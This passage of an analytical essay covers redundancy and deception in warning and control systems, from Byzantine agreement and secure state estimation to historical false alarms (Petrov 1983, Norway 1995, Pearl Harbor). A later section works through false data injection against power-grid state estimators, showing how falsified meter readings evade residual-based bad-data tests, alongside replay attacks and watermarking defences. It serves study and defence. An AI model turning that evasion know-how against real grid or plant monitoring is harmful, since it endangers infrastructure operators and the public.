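So far, one computer has received all the readings. A different problem arises when several computers must reach the same verdict and a faulty one may send conflicting messages to the others. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals trying to agree on a plan when some of them were traitors. (Ren and colleagues borrow the word for sensors that may send any value to one computer, which is an easier problem.)

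Suppose command post A sends either "attack" or "no attack" to posts B and C, which then tell each other what they received. All working posts must reach the same verdict, and if A is working, that verdict must be the one A sent.

Suppose one of three posts, A, B and C, may be faulty. B receives "attack" from A, but C reports that A sent it "no attack". If C is faulty, B must decide on "attack", because that is what A sent. But B would receive the same messages if A were faulty and had sent "attack" to B and "no attack" to C. B would still decide on "attack", while C, reasoning the same way, would decide on "no attack". The two working posts would contradict each other, so three posts cannot tolerate one faulty post.

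A fourth post, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each compare the value they received from A with the two values the others pass on, and take the majority. If A is faulty, the other three are working and have the same three values, so they reach the same verdict. If A is working and one of the others is faulty, each working receiver still has two correct values out of three.

In general, the system needs at least 3*m* + 1 processors to tolerate *m* faulty ones. If some method worked with only 3*m*, three posts could solve the three-post case by each simulating *m* processors, which is impossible. The limit disappears if the processors sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge. C can then show B the message that A signed, and the contradiction exposes A.

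In June 1980, a faulty circuit at NORAD sent conflicting numbers to other command posts. The posts could have agreed on one value by exchanging what they had received, but they still would not have known whether any missiles were coming. Lamport, Shostak and Pease's method ensures that all the working processors use the same inputs, but the system must still determine whether those inputs are true.

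### Recovering the state of a moving system

In many systems no single sensor measures everything of interest. A computer that tracks a missile needs both position and speed, for example, and may have to calculate one from several readings of the other. Researchers call the task secure state estimation when some of the sensors may be false. They usually describe the system with two equations:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*)

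*y*ᵢ(*t*) = *C*ᵢ *x*(*t*) + *e*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *x* is the state at time *t*, the matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and *C*ᵢ describes what sensor *i* measures. The error *e*ᵢ is zero for a good sensor and can take any value for a false one. The system is observable if the readings of good sensors, taken over several steps, determine the state.

With *s* false sensors and no noise, a computer can always recover the state if and only if the system stays observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed. Suppose two states could each explain the readings, given some set of *s* false sensors. The two sets contain at most 2*s* sensors in total, and the readings from all the other sensors must fit both states. If those readings are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

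*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) connects this condition with error-correcting codes. A code can repair *s* wrong symbols only if any two valid messages differ in more than 2*s* places. Similarly, any two states must produce different readings at more than 2*s* sensors.

If half or more of the sensors are false, removing 2*s* of them leaves none, so recovery is impossible. But a majority of good sensors is not always enough. Suppose an object moves in a straight line at constant speed, and a computer has two position sensors and one speed sensor. If one position sensor adds 150 kilometres to every reading, both position sensors still imply the same speed, so the speed reading is consistent with both. Two of the three sensors are good, but the computer cannot tell which position is right. It could if the speed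 sensor were replaced with a third good position sensor, because speed can be calculated from position readings over time.

### Noise and the cost of searching

Without noise, two good sensors measuring the same thing would give identical readings, so any difference would mean that at least one was false. Real sensors are noisy, so even good ones always differ a little. Mishra and colleagues account for this with a Kalman filter, a standard technique that predicts a system's next state and corrects the prediction with new measurements. For three sensors with at most one false, they choose two, combine their readings into an estimate, and check over a long period whether either sensor strays from it by more than noise would explain.

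A false sensor may still pass this check, but only if it does limited harm. Over a long enough period, the average error is almost certainly no worse than the designer would have to accept after identifying the false sensors, with only the least informative good ones left. But a warning system with minutes to decide may not have time to collect enough readings.

More generally, noise can hide small attacks. *An Optimal Graph-Search Method for Secure State Estimation* (Luo, Pajic and Zavlanos, 2019) calculates how large a false signal must be before the paper's method is certain to identify the right sensors. This threshold rises with the noise and depends on how much information the other sensors provide. Below it, the computer may accept a false sensor or reject a good one.

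The search can also take too long. In *Secure State Estimation* (2015), Mishra and colleagues run one Kalman filter for every possible set of good sensors. With 5 sensors and 2 false, there are only 10 sets. With 20 sensors and 9 false, there are 167,960, and with 50 sensors and 24 false, about 120 trillion. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of sensors grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

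Some faster methods replace the search with an easier calculation, but according to Luo and colleagues they often label good sensors as false. Their own method searches the combinations in an order that favours those with more good sensors, and backtracks when a choice turns out badly. In their simulations, it was faster and more accurate than the existing methods they compared it with. The designer also has to supply an upper limit on the number of false sensors.

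### A set of possible answers

A computer can tolerate more false sensors if it doesn't have to give a single answer. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that works even if all the sensors but one are false. It starts with a set known to contain the true state and calculates every state the system could have reached by the next step. For every group of sensors that might all be good, it finds the reachable states that fit all of the group's readings. It then reports all the states found for any of the groups.

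In one of their examples, the true value is 4, within a possible range of −20 to 20. Each of three sensors is accurate to within 0.1, but an attacker shifts two of them by about −10. The method narrows the value to two intervals, −6.12 to −5.9 and 3.83 to 4.03. A majority vote would have wrongly chosen about −6. The method's result includes the true value, but doesn't show which interval contains it.

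The guarantee holds only if every group of sensors that might be the only good ones can determine the state without the others. If all but one may be false, each sensor must be able to do this alone. The designer must also know the limits of the noise and have a correct starting set. If the designer in the example had assumed at most one false sensor, the method would have looked for pairs that agreed. Only the two false sensors would have agreed, so the answer would have excluded the true value.

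False readings far from the true value are the easiest to remove. A reading of 50 would not fit any reachable value, so the method would discard it. An attacker who stays within the reachable range can leave several possibilities that the method cannot rule out, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with time. The computer must then merge some of them, which makes the answer less precise.

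Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that if a system stays observable after the removal of any *s* sensors, instead of any 2*s*, only a finite number of states can explain noise-free readings. The object with two position sensors and a speed sensor meets this condition, and the computer can narrow the object's position down to two candidates.

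A short list of possible states is enough if one action is safe in all of them. For example, a vehicle that may be in either of two places can brake if braking is safe in both. Tan and colleagues prove that a controller can keep a system safe if, among other conditions, the false sensors can create doubt only about things that do not affect safety. Air defence often won't meet this condition. If one candidate is a missile heading for a city and the other is an airliner, the defenders need to know which it is, but the method leaves both possibilities open.

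### Independently written programs

Redundancy can also apply to the software that processes the inputs. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. Engineers already used duplicate hardware this way, because parts that wear out separately seldom fail together. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the same reasoning does not automatically apply to design mistakes in software.

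*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

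The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected from their separate failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, though only for this problem.

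In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined why different versions of a program failed on the same inputs. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that showed up on the same inputs because those inputs were hard to handle correctly. Keeping the programmers apart would not have prevented either kind of shared failure.

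Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the students had not followed the method's development rules. Knight and Leveson replied that they had set out only to test whether the versions failed independently, an assumption engineers were using to predict extremely high reliability. Avizienis had himself conjectured that separate programming would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults. That is a weaker claim than complete independence, and the experiment is consistent with it.

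In the published counts, a single version failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million. In a group of three versions chosen at random, two or more would fail together on about 37. If failures had been independent, that figure would have been about 1. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 19, whereas a designer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

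Les Hatton, a software researcher, later used the experiment to argue that several versions are still likely to be more reliable than one good one. His critics replied that this depends on how the benefit changes as the individual programs improve, and that other data cast doubt on his assumption. The money for extra versions might instead improve a single version. All the versions also share a specification, so if it leaves out the moon, a vote among 27 programs that follow it correctly will still report a missile.

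Language models have recently made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with them again. Versions written by one model could share mistakes learned from the same training data, as well as the difficulties that all programmers face. Counting the versions is not enough to predict how often they will fail together, so anyone relying on a vote among them would need to repeat Knight and Leveson's test.

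## What do plausibility checks catch, and what do they wrongly reject?

A vote among sensors or programs gives the wrong answer when most of them make the same mistake. A system can also use a plausibility check, which compares a report with what people know about the world. This check can reject a false report even when every sensor agrees on it, and it works with a single sensor. A physical check tests whether an object could move or shine as the report describes. A statistical check tests whether a measurement is too far from the value the system predicted, and a contextual check tests whether an enemy would attack in this way at this time. Each compares the report with an expectation, so each can also reject a true report of something nobody expected.

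### Bright spots that stay still

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) use public information to reconstruct a physical check in American early-warning satellites. Each satellite spins once every ten seconds and sweeps a row of about 6,000 infrared detectors across the Earth. Each detector records the light from a square about a kilometre wide. The satellite filters out the slowly varying background and sends any reading above a threshold to the ground. The system then compares the brightness of each square with its brightness ten seconds before and after. In that time a missile will usually have moved into another square, while a sunlit cloud will hardly have moved.

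This check removes most natural look-alikes, but it doesn't identify missiles. An object only has to move at about 100 metres a second across the satellite's view to leave its square in ten seconds, so a fast jet with a hot enough exhaust could also pass.

The choice of infrared wavelength also helps to remove false signals. Carbon dioxide and water vapour in a missile's exhaust shine brightly at certain wavelengths, and the same gases in the lower atmosphere absorb sunlight reflected from low clouds at those wavelengths. But they also absorb the missile's light, so the satellite cannot detect the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres. This delays detection by about one minute in a flight that lasts 25 or 30 minutes.

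### How large a gap is too large?

A tracking computer predicts where an object should be and then receives a measurement of where it is. The difference between the two is the residual. Neither the prediction nor the measurement is exact, so the designer needs a rule for how large a residual to accept. The chi-squared test divides each residual *r* by its standard deviation *σ*, which describes the usual size of the error, then squares the results and adds them up:

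*g* = (*r*₁ ÷ *σ*₁)² + (*r*₂ ÷ *σ*₂)² + …

If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, a designer can calculate how often *g* will exceed any threshold *h* by chance. With two measurements, the probability is e^(−*h*/2), so a designer willing to reject 1 per cent of good readings would set *h* at about 9.2.

Suppose the computer predicts a distance of 400 kilometres and a height of 200, and both residuals have a standard deviation of 2 kilometres. The radar measures 403 and 202. Then *g* = 1.5² + 1² = 3.25, and the computer accepts the reading. If the radar had measured 405 and 204, *g* would be 2.5² + 2² = 10.25, and the computer would reject the reading. Neither gap would be very unusual alone, but good readings produce a *g* this large only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

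With one reading a second and a 1 per cent rejection rate, a working radar fails the test about every 100 seconds. Raising *h* to 27.6 would reduce this to about once in 12 days. But a fault that added 10 kilometres to the distance would then pass if the readings were otherwise exact, because 5² is 25, which is below 27.6.

A large residual also doesn't show whether the measurement or the prediction is wrong. Suppose the radar loses sight of an object for a minute, while the object accelerates towards the radar at 10 metres per second squared. The object will end up 18 kilometres from its predicted distance, which gives a *g* of at least 81, so the computer will reject a correct reading. The designer can allow for such manoeuvres by increasing *σ*, but larger false readings will then pass too. An attacker who knows the prediction may be able to supply false readings that leave the residual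 unchanged.

### Five missiles from Montana

The best-known contextual check in missile warning took place in the Soviet Union on September 26, 1983. The Soviet military had accepted its first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), for service only the previous December. The satellites watched the American missile fields from a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, their command centre south of Moscow.

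Shortly after midnight, a computer algorithm reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the system gave the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the message on the computers changed from "launch" to "missile strike". According to Podvig, the system automatically sent the alarm to the command centre of the early-warning army, and the alarm appears to have reached the General Staff.

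The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. Forden and colleagues believe the satellite had detected real light, which would help explain this result. At the moment of the alarm, the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and the Sun would have been in line, in that order. High clouds over the missile fields could have reflected sunlight like a mirror, with little air above them to absorb it. As different clouds caught the light, the system would have counted new launches. Forden and colleagues present this as a guess, but it fits a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

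Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks. This one had passed them all, which he doubted was possible in the circumstances. If every check examined the same satellite signal, one strong reflection might have satisfied them all.

Other operators looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors and saw no missile. This was probably the best evidence against the alarm, but it was not fully independent, because the picture came from the same satellite and bypassed only the algorithm. Its strength also depended on how likely the operators were to see a real launch in the same difficult light.

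Petrov's accounts of this evidence vary. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian article, notes that he said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use the operators' information, and in others that the lack of confirmation helped him decide. Both may be true. He told the BBC that the rules required a decision based on the computer readouts, but the operators' report could still have made him doubt the computer.

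Podvig lists three other reasons for Petrov's decision. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, a real attack would involve far more missiles, and the system was new and known for false alarms. PBS quotes Petrov as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He told his superiors by phone that the alarm was false. He was never completely sure, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50.

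The small number of missiles could have been strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose one real attack in 1,000 would begin with five missiles or fewer, while half of the satellites' false alarms would show so few. A report that small would then reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of 500. But if Forden and colleagues are right, the number depended on the clouds over Montana. Forden told PBS that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake. Petrov's rule about how wars begin would have made a false alarm of that size more convincing.

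### How close was it?

In the popular account, Petrov may have saved the world. According to the BBC article, Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation, and he decided not to report the strike to his superiors but did call army headquarters to report a malfunction. By then the automatic alarm had probably reached headquarters too.

Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm still had to pass through the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces before the General Staff could act on it. He finds no evidence that officers at any of these levels were ready to treat it as a real attack. Alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, and operators knew the warning system was unreliable. Podvig concludes that Petrov's report helped, but that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false without it. Even if they had not, Soviet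 procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching.

PIR Center goes further and calls the event an "ordinary routine moment". It relies largely on a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said the satellites were still on trial and not yet connected to the system for controlling a response. But the military appointed a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister, which suggests the military did not consider the alarm routine.

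Podvig gives a specific reason, the launch procedure, to think that one satellite alarm would not have started a war. His case that senior officers would have recognized the alarm as false is weaker. Nobody has published a record of what they thought that night, and they had Petrov's assessment as well as the computer's. If he had confirmed the attack, they would have been judging different reports. They might still have rejected the alarm because there were only five missiles, but they would have been using the same contextual check as Petrov, with the same weakness.

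Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union also appears to have begun using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections. A filter that ignored bright spots whenever the Sun was in line would also ignore a real launch at that moment, but the second satellite could still detect it.

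### A single rocket from Norway

On January 25, 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. A radar near Olenegorsk in north-western Russia detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm.

A physical check was little help because this was a real rocket that moved much like an American Trident, a nuclear missile launched from submarines. According to Forden and colleagues, its discarded third stage trailed behind it at about the speed and distance of a Trident's first stage. The fourth stage, while firing, then resembled the Trident's second stage, and both rockets shed their nose cones at a similar height and speed. The radar's resolution was too low to tell the two rockets apart.

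The rocket was alone and heading away from Russia, so by Petrov's reasoning it should have been easy to dismiss. But its path crossed the route that missiles would take from the main American fields to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion there, high above the atmosphere, could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. A Russian newspaper article collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) says the military was studying this possibility at the time. In the earlier example, a warning of five missiles or fewer reduced the odds of an attack by a factor of 500. If planners thought that one attack in ten might begin with a single blinding shot, the factor would be only 5.

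Forden and colleagues believe that Russian satellites could see that no missiles had left the American fields. This would have been reassuring, because a blinding shot is hard to explain without other launches. The Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert.

The alarm might not have happened if the right people had been expecting the launch. Norway had sent a diplomatic note about it on December 21, and in Moscow 2x2 Television's *TV Interview with Norwegian Official on Rocket Launch* (1995), a Norwegian official says the Russians confirmed receiving it. In The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*, a Russian Foreign Ministry official says his ministry passed the notice to the Defence Ministry on December 28 and again on December 30. He was defending his own ministry, but he gave specific dates.

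Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators. He adds that the rocket was much larger than any launched from the site before, which may have contributed to the alarm. Even operators who had read the notice might have expected a smaller rocket, and according to one of the articles in Russia Matters, the notice gave the place of the launch but not the time. When Norway announced another research launch in January 1999, Russian sensors detected the rocket, and a military spokesman said it posed no threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time* (1999) contrasts this calm response with the events of 1995.

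Sources disagree about how far the 1995 alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal that connects the president to the military command, for the first time. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, also wrote that the alert had activated it. But Podvig has found no disinterested, knowledgeable source to confirm this, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that the story was meant to remind the world of Russia's nuclear weapons, because the war in Chechnya had damaged the country's image as a military power. Podvig told Russia Matters that he would rate the incident's seriousness at 3 out of 10.

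The dispute affects Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental war, which bases the chance of a launch in calm conditions on this one case. If the alarm never reached Yeltsin, their estimate of that chance rises from one in three to one in two.

### "Don't worry about it"

A check against expected events can also hide a real attack. On December 7, 1941, the army's radar stations on the Hawaiian island of Oahu were due to close at 7:00 a.m. Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were still operating the northern station at Opana. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, they detected approaching aircraft at 7:02. Newsday puts the distance at about 132 miles.

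At about 7:15 they telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter. The National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* explains that the centre's staff were not expecting any calls after the radars' closing time. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on temporary duty there, knew that a group of American B-17 bombers was due from San Francisco, and he told the operators not to worry. The aircraft on the radar were the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, more than 180 planes. The first bombs fell at 7:55, according to DocsTeach.

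Tyler's explanation was reasonable in some ways, since the bombers were real and expected that morning. A physical check would not have ruled it out, because the aircraft were approaching at about three miles a minute, a possible speed for a bomber. On most mornings, a large group of aircraft near Hawaii would have been American.

The size of the echo was a better clue. Awesome Stories quotes one of the operators saying it was the largest he had ever seen. The expected B-17s could explain approaching aircraft, but a small group of bombers would not normally produce such a large echo. A contextual check should compare how well each explanation fits the whole report. At Opana, the inquiry ended once there was one possible friendly explanation. Investigators eventually cleared Tyler of wrongdoing.

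Because the notice was missing in 1995, operators didn't have the true, harmless explanation, and Tyler's harmless explanation in 1941 was false. A better list of expected flights and launches would reduce false alarms, but an enemy who obtained the list could time an attack to match it.

### When the enemy knows the rule

People judge what is plausible mainly from past events and from their ideas about what an enemy would want to do. A system that rejects anything unprecedented will therefore reject some real attacks. It may have an excellent record until the first such attack, because unprecedented attacks are rare and strange false alarms are common.

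The problem is worse if the enemy can choose an attack that the system would reject as implausible. Suppose a machine dismisses any warning of fewer than 50 missiles. If 99 per cent of false alarms are that small but only 1 per cent of real attacks are, a small warning reduces the odds of an attack about a hundredfold. Now suppose the enemy learns the rule and begins half of its attacks with fewer than 50 missiles. A small warning then reduces the odds by only about half, and a machine that still follows the rule will miss 50 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent. It will still dismiss false alarms as well as before, so its peacetime record will not show the change.

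Keeping a plausibility rule secret offers some protection, although an enemy may be able to guess it. Petrov's belief that a war would begin with a massive attack was hardly secret, since he said his training had taught him to expect this.

A check is harder to evade if evading it makes the attack less effective. A missile has to move to reach its target, so an enemy cannot easily evade a test for movement. An attack with five missiles may pass unnoticed, but it will leave most of the other side's forces intact. This was part of Petrov's reasoning, as he said that five missiles could do little damage. The argument is weaker for a first shot that blinds the radars, because that shot is meant to make the next attack more effective. A check based only on habit, such as the belief that an enemy never attacks on a Sunday, gives almost no protection because the enemy can choose to attack on a Sunday.

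A system can also mark an implausible report as doubtful and keep collecting evidence instead of discarding it. At Opana, Lockard and Elliott tracked the aircraft until about 7:40, 25 minutes after their call, but the information centre did not act on what they had found. The Russians who tracked the Norwegian rocket waited to see where it was going. Waiting would have been much riskier in a real attack. Forden and colleagues estimate that Trident missiles from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after a radar first detected them.

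## What can an adversary do who chooses the inputs?

An enemy who knows a plausibility rule can shape a real attack to fit it. An enemy who can also write some of the reports has more choices, because a false report can describe anything. None of the false alarms described so far came from someone trying to fool the system, so most of the evidence about deception comes from other fields, especially power grids, industrial control and treaty monitoring.

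### How deception differs from accident

A deceiver starts from the radar's alarm rule and looks for inputs that will produce a particular response, whereas the moon would have risen over Thule whatever the rule was. Past error rates are therefore a poor guide to the risk of deception. In the earlier example, a common cause tripped every sensor about once in 11 years, so it was very unlikely to happen during any particular crisis, but an adversary who knew how to trigger it could do so whenever they chose.

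A deceiver can also make false reports agree. In June 1980, officers recognised the fault partly because different command posts saw different numbers of missiles. Someone faking a raid would send every post the same number.

Either kind of error may help an adversary, who might want to hide an attack or to make the defenders fire at an airliner. Suppose a system sounds the alarm when at least *k* of its *n* sensors detect an attack. An adversary needs control of *k* sensors to fake an attack, and of *n* − *k* + 1 to hide one, because that leaves only *k* − 1 to report it. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. With five sensors and a majority rule, the adversary needs three sensors to fake an attack or to hide one. If all five must agree, the adversary needs all five to fake an attack but only one sensor to hide a real attack.

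An adversary can also cause false alarms until people stop believing real ones. The sensor in the earlier examples gives a false alarm about once in six weeks, and each alarm multiplies the odds that an attack is under way by 990. If an adversary set it off during ten hours of every day, an alarm would multiply those odds by only about 2.4, although the sensor would still detect 99 per cent of attacks.

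Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley warn in *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018) that American operators would be reluctant to declare an emergency after false alarms an enemy had secretly arranged. They also imagine an enemy persuading operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. Officers who think a surprise attack very unlikely already tend to look for harmless explanations, which protects them against accidental alarms but makes this deception easier.

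Defenders who try too hard to remove false alarms can miss real attacks. Nuño and Standley describe this problem in the satellite system that detects nuclear explosions, where insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome". If the ground software waits for several sensors to agree before it reports an explosion, it is less likely to report a real one. Nuño and Standley blame suppliers with a financial interest in selling more sensors. An enemy who kept causing false alarms could push a defender towards the same mistake.

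### False readings that pass the consistency test

The residual test compares readings with the values that a model predicts. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how a set of false readings can pass it perfectly. They had published a first version of the result in 2009. A control centre cannot measure everything about a power grid directly, so it estimates the grid's state from meter readings:

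*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* is a list of *n* unknown quantities, *z* is a list of *m* readings, and *e* contains the meters' ordinary errors. The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the unknowns. The usual estimate is

*x̂* = *Kz*, where *K* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*

and *W* gives more weight to the more accurate meters. Multiplying *K* by *H* gives the identity matrix, so the estimate would be exact if the meters made no errors. The centre then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, and suspects bad data if its length exceeds a threshold.

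Now suppose an attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any list of changes to the unknown quantities.

new estimate = *K*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

new residual = *z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The estimate moves by *c* and the residual does not change. The false readings are the ones the meters would have given, with the same ordinary errors, if the grid's state had really differed by *c*, so no test of these readings alone can distinguish the attack from a real difference in state.

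In a small example, two power lines supply a town, and the two unknowns are the power flowing on each. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures the total. All three are equally accurate and read in megawatts. The mismatch is the sum of the two line readings minus the reading for the total, and the residual grows in proportion to it.

| Readings | Line 1 | Line 2 | Total | Mismatch | Estimated flows |
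|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 41 | 60 | 100 | 1 | 40.7 and 59.7 |
| 30 added to line 1 | 71 | 60 | 100 | 31 | 60.7 and 49.7 |
| 30 added to line 1 and to the total | 71 | 60 | 130 | 1 | 70.7 and 59.7 |
| 30 added to line 1 and taken from line 2 | 71 | 30 | 100 | 1 | 70.7 and 29.7 |

Changing one meter by 30 creates an obvious mismatch, but changing two can shift the estimate by 30 and leave the mismatch at 1. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always find such a change. Here *m* − *n* is 1, so any two meters are enough.

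An attacker can also use the errors that the test tolerates. If the centre accepts a mismatch of up to 5, adding 3 to the first meter raises the mismatch only to 4, and the estimate for that line rises by 2. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised attack. In their simulations, an attacker could still introduce errors this way without controlling the meters needed for an exact attack.

A large grid has far more meters than unknown quantities, but each quantity affects only the meters near it. In a standard test model with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 meters to give a chosen quantity a specific false value.

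### What the attacker must know and control

To calculate *Hc*, an attacker needs *H*, which depends on how the grid's lines are connected and on their electrical properties. *H* changes often, because engineers switch equipment off for maintenance and parts fail unexpectedly. Normally only the control centres have this information. The attacker must also alter the meters themselves or the data on its way to the centre, and many meters are inside protected substations. Liu and colleagues note that even then, an experienced operator might notice something odd.

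Their proof uses a linear approximation of a power grid, whose real equations are nonlinear. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that the weakness remains without the approximation. They represent every set of readings that the laws of physics allow as a point on a curved surface. The residual test measures how far the readings it receives are from this surface, so it cannot detect false readings that lie on it.

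Xiao and Weng also suggest that an attacker may not need to know *H*. In simulated grids with 14 to 200 junctions, they used past readings and the general form of the physical equations to construct false readings close to the surface, without the exact model of each grid. An attacker would still need those past readings and the ability to change current ones, but a defender should not rely on keeping the grid's layout secret.

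Defenders can use the same mathematics to decide which meters to protect. If the attacker cannot change certain meters, *Hc* must be zero at each of them. If those meters alone are enough to determine the state, the only solution is *c* = 0, and no false reading elsewhere can shift the estimate without changing the residual. In the example, protecting any two of the three meters is enough. In general, the defender must protect at least as many meters as there are unknowns. Without such protection, even better software has limits. Nakahira and Mo (2018) prove in *Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator* that, in noisy systems, too many corrupted sensors can make any estimator's error unbounded.

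The same reasoning applies to a missile track. When an adversary can write sensor reports, dual phenomenology helps only if breaking into the infrared data does not also give access to the radar data.

### Replayed readings and a secret test signal

An attacker can avoid the mathematics by recording genuine readings while a plant runs normally and replaying them to the control room during an attack on the equipment. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) attributes researchers' interest in these replay attacks to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran.

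Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of defences, why the residual test can miss a replay attack. The recording was once live data, so it has the same statistics. In many systems, the computer's predictions soon align with the recording, and the test then raises alarms as often as it would with no attack. In others, the predictions drift further from the recording, and the test eventually detects the attack.

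In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the commands the controller sends to the plant. Only the defender knows the signal in advance. Live readings will contain its effects, but a recording will contain those of an earlier signal. Researchers now call this physical watermarking.

Suppose a controller makes a small random change to a heater's power every second, which should move the next temperature reading by a known amount. These movements have half the standard deviation of the sensor's ordinary error. If the average squared residual is 1 for live readings, it will be 1.5 for a recording, because each recorded reading contains an old random movement and lacks the new one, and each of these adds 0.25. With a threshold that gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of tests, the controller would detect a replay about 12 per cent of the time from ten readings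 and 96 per cent from 200.

A stronger signal would speed up detection but also disturb the temperature more. In Mo and Sinopoli's basic design, doubling the signal's variance doubles both the expected rise in the squared residual and the loss of control performance. In one later design, the sensor alters its output in a way the receiver can undo, so the alteration does not disturb the plant when there is no attack.

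*Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) extends the idea to sensors that misreport what they observe. The devices that carry out the commands add the secret signal, check for it in the sensors' reports and can stop the automatic control if it is missing.

The test is weaker if the adversary understands the plant. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues propose active tests in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* because passive ones can fail against adversaries who have a model of the system and access to its channels. But Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016) found in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* that the original watermark can miss an adversary who works out how the plant responds, although it catches one who only eavesdrops. The first kind of adversary can calculate the readings each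 command should produce and send those instead of a recording. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues proposed using several watermarks to make this harder.

Active testing also requires a command that changes what the sensor measures. A missile-warning system has no such command for a distant launch site, because nothing it transmits can change how brightly a rocket motor there burns. Its operators could shine a known pattern of light at a satellite from the ground and look for it in the satellite's data. That would show that the detector was working and the data was live, but not whether another bright spot was a missile.

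A radar can do a little more, because it sends out its own pulses. If it varies them unpredictably, an adversary cannot fool it with a recording of old echoes. Thule's Moon Gater used a related method to exclude late echoes. Varying the pulses would not expose a decoy, because a decoy reflects the new pulses too.

### What a signed report proves

Arms-control treaties make the problem unusually difficult, because one country's sensors may have to operate on another's territory. To check whether a country is testing nuclear weapons underground, the other side wants seismic stations close to the test sites. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built an unattended station for this purpose in the late 1970s. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1988 that a network of such stations would have to defeat any credible attempt to evade or spoof it.

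The host country controls the ground around the station and perhaps the line that carries its data, so the monitoring country needs proof that the host has not altered anything. If the monitoring country shares a secret key with the sensor, it can check the sensor's messages, but it can also forge one and accuse the host of conducting a test. The host worries about this, and about whether the equipment is sending out other secrets.

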